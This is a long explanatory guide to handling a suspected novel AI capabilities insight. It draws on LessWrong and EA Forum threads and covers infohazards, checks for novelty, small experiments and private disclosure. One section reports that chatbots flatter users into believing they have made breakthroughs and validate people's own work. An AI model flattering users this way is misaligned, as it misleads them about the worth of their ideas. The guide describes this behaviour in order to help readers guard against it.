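# What to do if you think you have a novel AI capabilities insight

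## The question newcomers ask and the usual advice

A capabilities insight is an idea that would make AI systems more capable or cheaper to train, regardless of its effect on safety. People new to AI sometimes think they have had one, and some ask on LessWrong or the EA Forum what to do with it. LessWrong is a discussion site whose members have argued about the dangers of advanced AI since 2009. The EA Forum is the discussion site for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

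In most fields this question rarely comes up, because people with promising ideas publish them or try to sell them. But many regulars on these two forums expect companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, and fear that this will happen before anyone knows how to make it safe. If they are right, publicly posting a way to make AI more capable could do harm. So the usual advice is to keep the idea off the public internet, check whether it is new, and ask a trusted senior researcher or organisation about it in private.

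### Karl Krueger's idea

Karl Krueger asked on LessWrong what to do if you think you have a novel AI capabilities insight. He had what he called a weird idea for getting current AI systems to interact with the world in a more humanlike way, without any new architecture (the basic design of the underlying model). It might matter for capabilities, safety or both. He did not want to describe it in public because it might be an advance, but he also found it hard to believe that he had come up with one. He knew how easily outsiders turn into cranks, and he guessed that anybody working in the field would tell him they had tried it and nothing interesting had come of it.

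He listed seven things he could do: post the idea on LessWrong, tell a friend closer to AI research, email MIRI in capitals with a lot of exclamation marks, ask Claude (Anthropic's chatbot) and do whatever it told him, spend a week or more working out his own tests, do nothing and forget about it, or do something else. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded in 2000. It spent most of its history on the mathematics of making advanced AI safe, but since 2024 it has put most of its effort into persuading governments and the public to halt development of AI smarter than people.

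One commenter thought Krueger's best option was to test the idea himself, though that was a lot to ask for something so speculative, and he would not be at fault if he simply forgot it. He could also tell a friend, if he trusted the friend to forget the idea should it turn out to be dangerous. But he should expect less help than he hoped for, because nobody knows the whole field, so a friend might not know whether others had tried the idea, and unfamiliar ideas are harder to explain than they seem. The commenter advised him to run the tests if he had the time and energy. Otherwise, he should leave up the vague post he had already written, see whether any trustworthy AI scientist wrote to him privately, and forget the idea if none did.

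Another commenter wanted people to feel better about forgetting a dangerous idea. Someone who does so never finds out whether the idea mattered, and gets no credit. Many people will have the same idea and all of them have to drop it, but the one who doesn't gets the money and the praise. The commenter imagined that perhaps thirty people in the 1980s had found the same nasty trick with nuclear or biological weapons, and that all of them had kept quiet. No known case supports this guess, and a success of this kind would leave no evidence to check. Neither commenter recommended emailing MIRI, which Krueger seems to have suggested half as a joke.

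In the end he told a friend and then dropped the idea. He reported this in one line and didn't say what the friend thought of it.

### A design for AGI, and what became of it

In an earlier LessWrong thread, a poster thought he had a much bigger insight, a design for AGI that someone could build with current technology in three to five years, or sooner with a serious push. He granted that this was a bold claim and that the design might well not work. He asked whether to treat posts about such designs as a memetic hazard, an idea that does damage by spreading. He was inclined to discuss it quietly with people in AI safety, who could tell him whether it was feasible and start working on how to make it safe. He thought that would be much easier than working on safety for a machine whose design nobody knew yet.

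The answers ranged from silence to publication. One commenter backed the plan of starting with a small private discussion. Another made a habit of never talking about such things. This commenter had specific views on what current AI lacked, and reasoned that sharing them had only a downside, because it would bring AGI slightly closer if the views were right and change nothing if they were wrong. This reasoning leaves out the possibility that a correct idea also helps safety work. The commenter partly conceded this, since they had already hinted at earlier versions of the views in safety writing and were willing to say more if safety work came to depend on them.

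The longest answer told the asker that he was probably wrong, then considered what he should do if he was right. Somebody else had probably thought of the same design, or soon would. At least 95 per cent of those people would ignore it, but only one had to publish the idea, try to build it, or mention it to somebody who would. The asker therefore had limited time and could not know how much. Telling anyone could not be undone, but it was still probably his main option. He would have to give his advisers full information, or their advice would probably be wrong, and each of them might then do something he didn't like. The commenter distrusted fixed rules about whom to tell and when, and thought them a last resort for people who could not work out the consequences of their particular case.

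Another commenter told him to stop talking and build it. The commenter argued that a scaled-down version would teach him more than any discussion, and would be perfectly safe if he limited its computing power and kept it away from important systems. If he couldn't build it, the commenter said, he wasn't at the top of the field, so his design was probably wrong and he could safely publish it.

Another participant disagreed with both parts of this. Somebody might see the small version and scale it up, and with some designs the builder would learn little from it about how a large version will behave. The participant also argued that publishing only makes sense if the design has a meaningful chance of being right, so an author who is convinced it has none should drop it. This is a good objection, because low odds of being right make publication safe but also nearly pointless, except perhaps as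 a way for the author to learn why the design fails.

The asker replied that he would not call himself a world-class engineer and would probably stick to research and prototypes until he could prove some of his hypotheses.

The design was probably published eventually. On 5 April 2023 a LessWrong user called Ozyrus posted *ICA Simulacra*, explaining that he had written it about a year before and held it back for fear of "burning timelines", forum slang for shortening the time left before AGI. Ozyrus does not mention the earlier thread, so we can only infer that he started it. But the two posts match closely, since both come from someone doing his own research who saw a route to AGI through existing models and worried that describing it would speed things up.

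Ozyrus proposed running a language model, a program that continues a given text, in a loop. One part of the model's input sets out the agent's identity, including its goals and taboos. Another part describes its surroundings, such as the contents of a browser window. The model outputs an action, small programs carry it out by typing or clicking, and the result changes the description of the surroundings for the next round. A database serves as memory. At regular intervals, the model is also trained further on the agent's recent history, which Ozyrus compared to sleep. He put the chance that the first weak AGI would have this form at 90 per cent or more.

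By the time he posted it, other people had built early versions. He pointed to LangChain, a toolkit for building programs around language models, and to an autonomous agent someone had made with it, and concluded that the idea was no longer secret, if it ever had been. A commenter added that LangChain had just raised $10 million and that a single programmer could now build a pretty capable agent. A week later, in *Alignment of AutoGPT agents*, Ozyrus replaced his own name for the design with that of AutoGPT, a similar open-source program that had just become popular.

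Ozyrus described himself as an aspiring researcher of 27, yet he was roughly right about where the field was going. This is evidence against the view that only top researchers have designs worth hiding. He was also far from the only person with the idea, and his year of silence did not stop anyone from building such agents. Nobody can say whether posting earlier would have sped up their development. But his silence had a downside by his own standards, because he thought these agents were good for safety and wanted researchers to start studying them at once. He expected much of the agents' reasoning to take place in text that people can read. Oddly, the draft he held back seems to have already said that it was safe to post, because the computing power and training data for a dangerous version did not yet exist.

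### Why an idea could be dangerous

Both askers were worried about helping the wrong kind of research. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, while alignment research tries to make them pursue what people intend, or what is good. Seth Herd, a former cognitive neuroscientist who now works on alignment, describes it as studying how to give AIs goals or values in line with ours, so that we don't compete with our own creations. If we fail, he expects AIs to outsmart us and treat us as we treat ants. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky lists reasons why he thinks AGI will kill his readers.

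That leads easily to worrying about single ideas. If a capabilities insight brings forward the date when somebody builds AGI, alignment researchers have less time to solve their problem before then, and they may not manage it. Some people on LessWrong add that lost time hurts alignment more than it hurts capabilities, because more of the alignment work has to happen in sequence and extra researchers cannot make up for missing years. This reasoning depends on the premise that AGI is likely to be deadly unless someone solves alignment first, so a newcomer who rejects that premise has much less reason to keep quiet.

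In practice, the two kinds of research are hard to separate, and an idea sincerely meant for safety may still speed up capabilities. Krueger could not say which kind his idea belonged to, and Ozyrus thought his own design was both a path to AGI and a chance to make AGI safe. The problem is not limited to newcomers. In *Writing*, Daniel Tan guessed in May 2026 that AI companies probably have a stock of alignment findings they can never publish, because the findings are too close to trade secrets about how they train their models.

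The forums call this sort of danger an information hazard, usually shortened to "infohazard". The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom also sorted such hazards into types, and Vasco Grilo collected the definitions in *Types of information hazards* (2022). A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A newcomer's sketch of a new method would normally be an idea hazard, in which a general idea is dangerous even without a detailed specification. Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, in which pointing to a potent idea can add to the risk even when the idea is already known, so finding one's idea in an old paper doesn't quite settle whether to advertise it.

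Yudkowsky objected to this broad use of the word in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* (2022). He imagined a cheap way of making nuclear weapons from household materials. Knowing it would not hurt the average person, who could even sell it, but society would much prefer that nobody knew. He wanted to keep "infohazard" for the stranger case of information that a person would rather not hear for their own sake, such as the ending of a novel they are halfway through. For information like the bomb method, he considered "sociohazard" and a commenter's "outfohazard" before settling on "exfohazard". One reader answered that people in biodefence already used "infohazard" in Bostrom's sense and should be allowed to keep it. LessWrong's *Information Hazards* page still defines the word broadly, and it warns that excessive control of information carries its own risks.

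A capabilities insight, if it is a hazard at all, is what Yudkowsky calls an exfohazard. Knowing it does not harm the person who has it, and might make them rich.

### Hold back, check, ask in private

The usual advice has three steps. The first is to hold off on posting the idea publicly or describing it in enough detail for a stranger to use. Publishing too early is the one mistake that can't be undone, because people who have read the idea will still know it. Someone who waits a month can still publish afterward. The case for staying silent permanently is separate and much more contentious.

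The second step is to check whether the idea is new and whether it works, since most such ideas fail at least one of these tests. *leogao's Shortform*, a running series of research notes, warns that most plausible-sounding techniques don't work, and that most of those that seem to work only beat a weak baseline, the unmodified method used for comparison. Checking spares the newcomer months of needless worry and spares senior people many letters about methods they tried years ago.

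The third is private review, which means showing the idea to a few chosen people before deciding whether to publish. It helps because someone judging their own idea alone may be too excited to see the harm in it or too frightened to see that it is harmless. They may also bury something that alignment researchers could have used. People mention MIRI at this point because it has long been associated with the fear behind the advice.

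People do not always take the steps in this order. The man with the AGI design wanted the private conversation first, to find out whether the design was feasible, and Krueger went to a friend without running any tests.

No organisation officially backs the advice. It is a custom among people who post on two forums, and the version a newcomer gets depends on who comments that day. Members have asked for something firmer. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, posted "Needed: AI infohazard policy" on LessWrong in September 2020, and in November 2022 Roman Leventov was still asking there what the current best policy was. The EA Forum's *Information hazard* listing includes a question from August 2022 about how to disclose a new risk to humanity's survival, and one from March 2023 about how to navigate potential infohazards. In October 2024 a LessWrong user asked whether there was a known way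 to find others who had come across the same potential infohazard without making it public. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published a policy in July 2022, but for its own internal use. A newcomer who follows the custom has no official body to contact, and whoever receives the idea has no duty to answer or to keep it secret.

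## How to check whether the idea is new and works

### Why the odds are poor

Most ideas for improving AI systems don't work, even when they come from professionals. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, let an AI coding agent spend two days looking for ways to train a small language model faster. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, it trained 11 per cent faster.

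Modded-nanoGPT is a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight high-end chips. In *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), a member of a three-person student team from a Yale class describes going through dozens of failed experiments before finding a change that cut the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds.

leogao, who wrote the warning about weak baselines, made a more general argument in 2024, in reply to a LessWrong post urging people to keep nearly all AI ideas private. Ideas that help capabilities a lot are hard to come up with, and most papers make no real progress. A good idea doesn't spread by itself either, because everyone in the field is busy promoting their own, and someone with no record of being right will struggle to persuade anybody. leogao thought high-level ideas were worth little in themselves, since there are far too many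 of them. The scarce thing is knowing which ones are correct, and people mostly learn that from experiments or from researchers they already trust.

One commenter agreed in a long reply and explained why outsiders are especially likely to misjudge their ideas. The frontier of AI research is far beyond what a newcomer knows, and much of it is secret, so someone who neither works at a leading company nor keeps up with the literature will naturally think their ideas are newer than they are. The commenter also thought that newcomers get a misleading picture of the field's history. Some famous techniques worked, but arguably not for the reasons their inventors gave, and many brilliant ideas turned out to be useless. Few people teach the useless ideas, so insight seems to have driven more of the progress than it did.

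Experts can't reliably predict which research ideas will work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which 25 specialists in language processing judged which of two ideas had done better in experiments. They worked in groups of five, which spent over 45 minutes in total on each prediction, and were right 48.9 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The 45 pairs of ideas were deliberately difficult, so experts probably do better on ordinary ones. Still, a newcomer's strong feeling that an idea must work is weak evidence that it does.

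### Two ideas that spread anyway

In 2023 a Reddit user called bloc97 posted a way to make Meta's LLaMA models handle longer texts. These models represent each word's position by rotating sets of numbers at different speeds. Existing methods handled longer texts by squeezing all the positions closer together, which made the order of neighbouring words hard for the model to distinguish. The new method instead changed the speeds relative to one another, so that neighbours stayed distinct. The change took three lines of code, and bloc97 derived the formula over lunch.

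AI companies adopted it within months. *YaRN* (2023), a paper on a successor method, reports that Code Llama already used the trick and that Qwen 7B used a variant. *How LLMs Scaled from 512 to 2M Context* (2025) lists Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss among the models that use the successor.

bloc97 had read a recent Meta paper on the same problem, compared the new method with the old one on 40 long prompts, and shared a notebook that anyone could use to rerun the test. People were also working on LLaMA in the open, so an outsider could see the latest work in this area.

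The second case is Muon, an optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. It came out of the modded-nanoGPT contest, and Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) published it in a blog post, *Muon*, rather than through the usual channels. PyTorch reports significant adoption by leading AI companies, including Moonshot AI, which used it to train Kimi-K2-Thinking. But Muon is a weaker example of an outsider's success, because two of its seven contributors, Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, were already publishing theory about optimizers.

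In both cases other people could check the claim themselves in an afternoon or so. This partly answers leogao's point about reputation, because an unknown person needs much less reputation if others can repeat their test quickly and easily.

### Put the idea in one sentence

The first step is to write down the idea in one sentence, with a prediction that a measurement could prove wrong. "Models should learn more like children" is too vague to test, but it could become "A model that sees short texts before long ones will reach the same accuracy with 10 per cent less training." Ideas about behaviour take more thought, but Krueger could have predicted that people comparing two conversations, without knowing which system produced each, would find his modified system more humanlike at least 60 per cent of the time. Ozyrus could have predicted that his agent would finish more of a fixed list of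 web tasks than the same model without the loop and memory.

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, posted by the LessWrong user eggsyntax in September 2025, is a guide for people who believe they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help. According to the guide, an idea qualifies as science only if it has a specific, testable, quantitative hypothesis and an experiment that would show if it were false. The person should also preregister the prediction, which means recording it before running the experiment, and eggsyntax recommends a free online registry for this. Someone who wants to keep the idea private can record the prediction in a dated file on their own computer. The file won't convince strangers, but it will keep the person from changing the prediction after seeing the result.

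Charlie Steiner, another LessWrong user, thought this was the weakest part of the guide. Scientists often work without a hypothesis, as when they do observational studies or build equipment, and a theory can be valuable because it explains old results more simply. He worried that hopeful readers would feel that someone had set an unrealistic standard just to win an argument against them. He would instead ask whether the person knows the state of the art in the field they think they have advanced, and whether they have done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists.

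eggsyntax agreed with most of this but kept the text. Readers whom a chatbot had fooled would seize on any exception and decide that their own ideas didn't need a hypothesis either.

Steiner is right about science in general, but his objection matters less here because somebody should be able to measure whether a capabilities insight works as claimed. His question about the state of the art is harder to dismiss, and it leads to the next step.

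### Search for earlier work

A search for prior art should start with the mechanism rather than the newcomer's name for it. Someone who calls their method "sleep for AI" will find little under that name but may find a lot of work on training a model further on its own recent history. Once they find one relevant paper, they can check its references and look up later papers that cite it.

Searching only papers can miss earlier work. Muon first appeared in a blog post and bloc97's trick on Reddit, so anyone who searched only papers at the time would have concluded that both were new. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that many of the contest's latest improvements had not been published outside its code repository. Code and the discussions attached to it also belong in the search.

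AI agents now try out training ideas in bulk, and their logs can also help you check whether yours has been tried. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives the results of 153 runs in which 18 AI models worked on their own to improve the optimizer in a version of the NanoGPT speedrun contest. The baseline needed 3,290 training steps. The best AI, Fable 5, got this down to 2,726, compared with a human record of 2,600. Researchers seldom write up failures, so the 41 complete logs the company posted should be a good place to find ideas that an agent tried and dropped.

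That is also why a search can show that an idea is old but not that it is new. If other people had already tried Krueger's idea, as he suspected, they would probably have left no trace.

### Get a critique from a fresh AI session

A chatbot can find errors and earlier work quickly, but the one that helped develop the idea is the wrong one to ask. The guide by eggsyntax lists signs that a chatbot has flattered someone into believing they have made a breakthrough. One sign is that the conversation has lasted more than eight turns or the chatbot's memory is switched on. Others are that the person has not published peer-reviewed research in the area, that the idea mixes several fields and relies on words like "recursive", "quantum" and "emergent", and that the chatbot praises the person as well as the idea. The chatbot may also have told them that their doubts show they are right.

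The user should give a written description of the idea to a leading model that has never seen it, through a new account or with memory and personalisation off. The guide's prompt doesn't reveal that the user wrote the document, because models often validate people's own work instead of criticising it. With this prompt, the user asks whether the project is valid and new, whether the mathematics is right, and whether this is interesting research or a case of someone fooling themselves. The user should decide how much weight to give the answer before reading it. If the answer is negative, they should resist showing it to the first chatbot, which will probably explain it away.

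eggsyntax recommended GPT-5-Thinking and Claude Opus 4.1. Newer models have replaced both, and someone doing this in late 2026 should use the strongest ones available, preferably from two companies. The precautions still apply, since a more capable model can also flatter more convincingly.

A model's verdict on novelty is the least trustworthy part of its answer. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found that models including GPT-5 and o3 were strongly reluctant to call an idea "not novel". *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 1,381 research ideas that human experts had rated for novelty from 1 to 5. The models avoided both ends of the scale. A model can therefore call an idea moderately original when experts would dismiss it as old.

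AI judges may rate ideas even more highly if a chatbot helped write them. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found that AI judges consistently rated AI-written research questions as highly novel, contradicting human experts. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) found that small changes to the prompt swung the judges' accuracy, especially on AI-written ideas. So no single wording of the question is reliable, including eggsyntax's.

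One of the guide's readers suggested asking a chatbot "Is there prior art here?" rather than whether the idea is new. Chatbots tend to report something when asked to search, so an empty result is more informative than a "yes" to the other question. If the chatbot names a paper, the user can read it.

Asking a chatbot about the idea also discloses it to a company that may well be building AI systems and could use a capabilities insight better than almost anyone. How long the company keeps conversations, and whether it trains on them, depends on the company, the type of account and the settings, and the terms change. Anyone worried about this should read the current terms before pasting anything in, and check the settings again on a new account, which starts with the company's defaults. They can ask about the general method and leave out the detail that seems new. They can also run a model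 with downloadable weights on their own computer, which keeps the text there but usually gives weaker criticism.

### Run a small experiment

Even a good critique can't replace a test. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each of them an idea from a human expert or an AI model. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out, and other experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. Before the experiments, reviewers rated the AI's ideas 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.8. Afterward, the AI's ideas scored 4.1, while the human ideas stayed at 4.8. The AI was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now old, and newer models may have better ideas. But for most measures the scores before and after were only weakly related, which suggests that it's hard to judge an idea just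 by reading it.

The test should compare the idea with a good baseline and change as little else as possible. An invented example shows what can go wrong. Someone trains a small language model five times in the ordinary way and five times with a new method, using a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run) each time. They measure validation loss, the model's error in predicting text it has not trained on. The baseline averages 3.280 and the new method 3.274, with a standard deviation of 0.004 between runs in each group.

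A gap of 0.006 could be luck. The standard error of the difference between two averages of five runs is 0.004 × √(1/5 + 1/5), or about 0.0025, so the gap is about 2.4 standard errors. If the method did nothing, a gap at least this large in its favour would turn up roughly 2 per cent of the time. That is encouraging for a single prediction written down beforehand, but much less so for someone who has been trying things all month. A person who tests twenty useless methods this way, with new baseline runs for each, has a better than one in three chance of seeing at least one such gap. Prime Intellect notes that results in the optimizer contest have to clear a statistical noise floor to prevent "seed hacking", which means picking out lucky seeds.

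Then the experimenter tunes the baseline's learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step of training. They had copied the original value from an old tutorial, and a better one brings the baseline to 3.273. They run the same search for the new method but find no better value, so it stays at 3.274 and no longer beats the baseline. The new method had probably just been making up for a badly chosen learning rate.

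Professionals make this mistake too. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten optimizers against AdamW, the long-standing default. Earlier papers had often reported that their new optimizers trained models up to twice as fast. Wen and colleagues got a twofold speedup for a small model just by tuning the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe. Once they had tuned all the optimizers properly, no rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The ranking of two optimizers could also reverse late in training, so if you stop a comparison early to save money, you may pick the wrong one.

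A newcomer can avoid some of this by starting from the public modded-nanoGPT code, which many people have already tuned extensively. They can test the idea privately on their own machine, but submitting a record would make it public.

If the gain remains after tuning, the next step is to test it at other model sizes. AI companies care about models far larger than anything a newcomer can train, and gains often shrink as models grow. In tests by Wen and colleagues, the best optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Testing at three or four sizes can reveal such a trend, provided the experimenter tunes both methods at each. A gain that holds steady across them is much more interesting, and more worrying, than a large gain that halves with each increase in size.

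### Is the test itself capabilities work?

In the thread about the AGI design, one commenter told the asker to stop talking and build it, and another objected that a small version may reveal little about a large one. The evidence on optimizers partly supports both. The shrinking gains showed up well below the size of a commercial model, so small tests were enough to reveal the problem. But Muon had been shown to work only on small models until *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) identified two changes it needed to scale up. A newcomer who tried the original on a bigger model might have seen it perform poorly and wrongly given up. A small test could also miss a design's abilities entirely if they appear only at large scale.

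The other objection came from the commenter who endorsed leogao's argument. They thought that going out of one's way to test a capabilities idea was an obvious sign of doing capabilities work, and that people who say they care about safety should perhaps work on safety instead. This advice is hard to combine with the same commenter's warning that people who are too scared to investigate their ideas may keep overestimating them.

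leogao's argument helps here. If the scarce thing is knowing which ideas are right, then an untested idea is worth little to an AI company, and a successful test is what makes it valuable. The danger therefore comes mostly from a positive result that gets out. A negative one, which is far more likely, harms nobody and ends the worry. This favours a small private test for someone who would otherwise spend months fretting or write to strangers about it. The case gets weaker with each larger model, because by then the newcomer is doing the company's work for it. And someone who is content to drop the idea, as Krueger was, has no need to test it at all.

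## Whom to tell in private, and who gets heard

A newcomer whose idea survives a search for earlier work and a small test may still want to ask someone about it in private. The forums have no established channel for this, and even the person who urged LessWrong's users to keep nearly all AI ideas private admitted this. So the newcomer has to choose whom to tell, and the people best able to judge the idea often have the most reason to use it.

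### Two threads about where to send an idea

A LessWrong user posted what they thought was an advance in self-organised neural networks, which work out much of their own structure instead of following a designer's plan. This reminded one reader of responsible disclosure in software, where someone who finds a security hole tells the maker privately, giving the maker time to fix it before criminals learn of it. The reader asked whether anything similar existed for fundamental advances in AI, and whom you would tell, suggesting a private message to Yudkowsky as one possibility.

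Another reader wanted MIRI to set up a form or email address for people who feared that their own advance in AI might end the world, along with Cold War-style hotlines to the leading AI companies. Someone objected that MIRI did not, as far as they knew, do capabilities research, so it probably wouldn't do much with a capabilities idea. The reply was that MIRI could advise on alignment and help rival developers coordinate, and might also pass the idea to the few capabilities researchers it trusted. The best reason anyone gave for not writing to those researchers directly was that an outsider can more easily recognise MIRI as a responsible go-between.

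The comparison with reporting a software security flaw is weaker than it looks. A software company can fix the flaw and wants to, whereas nobody can patch a way of making AI more capable, and a company that hears about one will probably want to use it.

The form would not have helped here. The poster had already made the idea public, and had to look up Yudkowsky after a commenter explained the joke about messaging him.

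In the other thread, the asker had found a capabilities paper that "kinda spooks me". It described something that ran on individual computers, and it was circulating in a discussion group. The asker feared that the group's members would happily use it to gain power, and was inclined to share it as a draft post with a few people who ought to know.

The suggestions conflicted. One person recommended finding a trusted confidant first, and strongly favoured doing nothing if there was a risk of the unilateralist's curse (when many people can each act alone, the one most in favour decides for everyone). Another would have posted the paper on LessWrong, because safety researchers would see it there and capabilities groups would gain little. A third suggested emailing it to Anthropic, and thought the company shouldn't say much in return but should at least show that it had understood. If it didn't,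 this person advised trying the next friendliest alignment researchers, and continuing until telling one more person would do more harm than good.

The respondent who gave the most definite answer said that people were setting up an organisation for this purpose, and vouched for them after talking to them. Until it was ready, the respondent advised filling in a form for effective altruism's community health team, which mostly handles conflict and misconduct inside the movement, and marking it for the attention of the "AGI risk landscape watch team". The organisation does not seem ever to have announced itself under that name, and the form may no longer reach anyone.

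The asker later added that the paper turned out to be "small potatoes" and that this had happened before, though they still thought the approach was promising. A false alarm like this is a good reason to check an idea before writing to strangers about it. It also means the thread doesn't show how any of the suggested recipients would respond.

### What each recipient can judge, and what it wants

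A friend closer to the field is the easiest person to reach, and Krueger chose such a friend. The friend will probably answer, can tell you whether your explanation makes sense, and may know a specialist. But friends want to be kind, and few can tell whether a training method is new.

A senior alignment researcher can usually judge more, and is more likely to care about the harm. But many alignment researchers work at AI companies, so the newcomer should find out who employs them before sending anything. The famous ones are also hard to reach. Yudkowsky warns on his contact page that he is not interested in anyone's amazing new theory of AI unless they can derive the formula for propagating updates in a Bayesian network. Such a network is a diagram of how the probabilities of connected things depend on one another. He also can't answer all his email, so someone who gets no reply may try once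 more and should then give up. Any good chatbot can now derive the formula, so it is a poor filter, but the advice about giving up applies to most busy people.

A less famous researcher is often the better choice. A doctoral student who recently studied the same mechanism may know more about it than a famous researcher does, and the search for earlier work will have turned up the names of such people. But they make their careers by publishing, so before describing the idea, the newcomer has to ask whether they will keep it secret.

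MIRI is a worse fit than its reputation suggests. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said that it had prioritized policy, communications and technical governance over technical alignment research, and that it was already short of Yudkowsky's time and energy. When it appealed for money in December 2025, it had a communications team and a governance team, and supported only a small amount of alignment research (MIRI, 2025). Its recent updates include policy memos, such as one on China's willingness to discuss AI governance, and a giveaway of 1,000 copies of its leaders' book. In June it introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news and commentary channel (*Announcing*, 2026).

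MIRI's great advantage as a confidant is that it has less reason than almost anyone to build or sell the idea, because it wants all AI development to stop until somebody has solved alignment. For the same reason, it is likely to advise silence about anything that might work, which is not much help to a person who wants to know whether the idea works. MIRI's general email address is the obvious place to write, but MIRI offered it in the fundraiser to people interested in jobs, and Yudkowsky's page gives it to people who want to devote serious time or money to the cause. A short message there takes little effort, but the newcomer shouldn't put off other plans while waiting for an answer.

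An AI company could test the idea better than anybody, and would also gain most from it. An employee who promises to keep the idea secret may still have a duty to tell their employer. Companies take reports of security flaws, but a better training method isn't a flaw, and a company that receives the idea in an unsolicited email has no obligation to keep it secret. Telling a company makes most sense for someone who trusts it far more than its rivals and would not mind if it used the idea.

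Funders have been more welcoming, at least in biology. When an EA Forum user asked in 2022 how to disclose a new risk to humanity's survival, several people recommended Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder they considered widely trusted and used to such problems. A member of its biosecurity team then offered to help and shared a contact form that people could fill in anonymously. A funder's staff may not be able to assess a training method, but they know who can. They also decide who gets grants, so a newcomer hoping for one has a reason to exaggerate. The offer covered biosecurity and is several years old, so anyone with an AI idea should ask whether the funder will consider it.

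A government institute is probably the wrong place for most such ideas. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation mainly test models companies have already built. Both governments also want their countries to do well in AI, so an official might not want a useful idea forgotten. Either institute would be a better choice if the newcomer had found a specific danger in an existing model.

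For most people, then, a sensible order is a friend first and then one specialist who doesn't work for an AI company.

### How to ask without giving the idea away

The best practical advice comes from the biosecurity specialists who answered the 2022 question. One recommended disclosing in whatever way most helps good actors relative to bad ones, which usually means something between telling everyone and telling no one. He did not need the details in a first message and advised people to leave them out. The specialist with the contact form also asked people to omit details at first, and offered to arrange a safer way to talk afterward, such as a phone call.

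Sharing the idea in stages partly resolves the dilemma from the thread about the AGI design, that advisers need full information but may then do something the asker doesn't like. A stranger can decide whether to help without knowing how the method works. Only someone who has agreed to help needs the rest, and that person should get all of it, because someone who has heard only part of an idea is likely to give a confident but useless answer.

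Each additional adviser makes a leak more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 5 per cent chance of letting the idea out, independently of the others. With two advisers the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.95², or about 10 per cent, and with ten it is about 40 per cent. A second opinion may well be worth the extra risk because it can catch a mistake in the first, but a tenth almost certainly isn't.

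Before the person with the idea shares it in full, they and the adviser should agree on who else may see it, including whether the adviser may share it with their employer or paste it into a chatbot. They should also agree on what happens if the adviser later thinks the idea should be public. The agreement will rest on trust, since few researchers will sign a contract to read a stranger's idea.

The weakness of a first message without details is that it looks like every other message from someone with a secret breakthrough. A test result helps, because it gives the reader something to judge without revealing the method. A message might read:

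> I'm a programmer with no research background, and I think I've found a change to training that makes small language models learn faster. It cut training steps by about 8 per cent at three model sizes, against a baseline I tuned just as carefully, and I've found no earlier work that uses it. I haven't posted it anywhere, and I've left the method out of this message, because I can't tell whether sharing it would do harm. Would you read a one-page description if we first agreed who else could see it, or can you suggest somebody better to ask?

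Someone who has not tested their idea should say so and ask a smaller question, such as whether the recipient knows of work on the general topic.

### Who gets left out

Critics could fairly call private review gatekeeping, because it works best for people who already know a researcher or are well known enough to get their email opened. A newcomer has neither advantage and can't earn a reputation from work that must stay private. bloc97 avoided this problem by posting the LLaMA trick with a test that anyone could repeat. If bloc97 had followed the usual advice and written to an expert, the expert might not have replied.

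One reader of eggsyntax's guide said they found it midway through a project that combined several fields, with a chatbot helping to organise their reasoning, and that its warning signs matched their situation eerily well. They felt crushed and humiliated, but half-convinced themselves that the guide didn't apply to them and carried on with a constant sense of dread. They wouldn't post the ideas publicly in case the ideas were good, and the experts they wrote to never replied. They eventually decided to write something for peer review, because reviewers would have to make an honest attempt to assess it.

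They did not say whether the ideas were about AI capabilities, or whether anything came of the paper, so their story can't show that the experts missed something valuable. But it does show that someone can follow the advice and get stuck. They couldn't publish, nobody would review the work in private, and they weren't ready to drop it. Peer review may not solve this problem either, because editors reject many papers without sending them to reviewers, and a paper that is accepted becomes public.

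This reader blamed the volume of mail more than the experts, guessing that they were swamped with nonsense that looked like the reader's own work. That is plausible, because a chatbot can now turn a weak idea into a professional-looking paper in an afternoon, while checking it still takes a specialist's time. But in the 2022 thread, one specialist expected that he and his colleagues would far rather have someone pester them with a mistaken worry than see a serious one spread because its finder was too nervous to write. Both accounts can be true, since he was speaking for biosecurity specialists before ChatGPT existed, and people who answer such a question on a forum are probably more willing than most to hear from strangers. His answer is still a reason to send the email, since the worst likely result for the sender is silence.

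### Why LessWrong is not a private reviewer

Someone who gets no answer but wants to keep the idea secret would be making a mistake by submitting it to LessWrong for the moderators to judge, because even rejected submissions are published. Moderators review every new user's first post or comment before it appears, but LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains that they put what they reject on a public page, usually with a reason, so that users can catch the moderators' errors.

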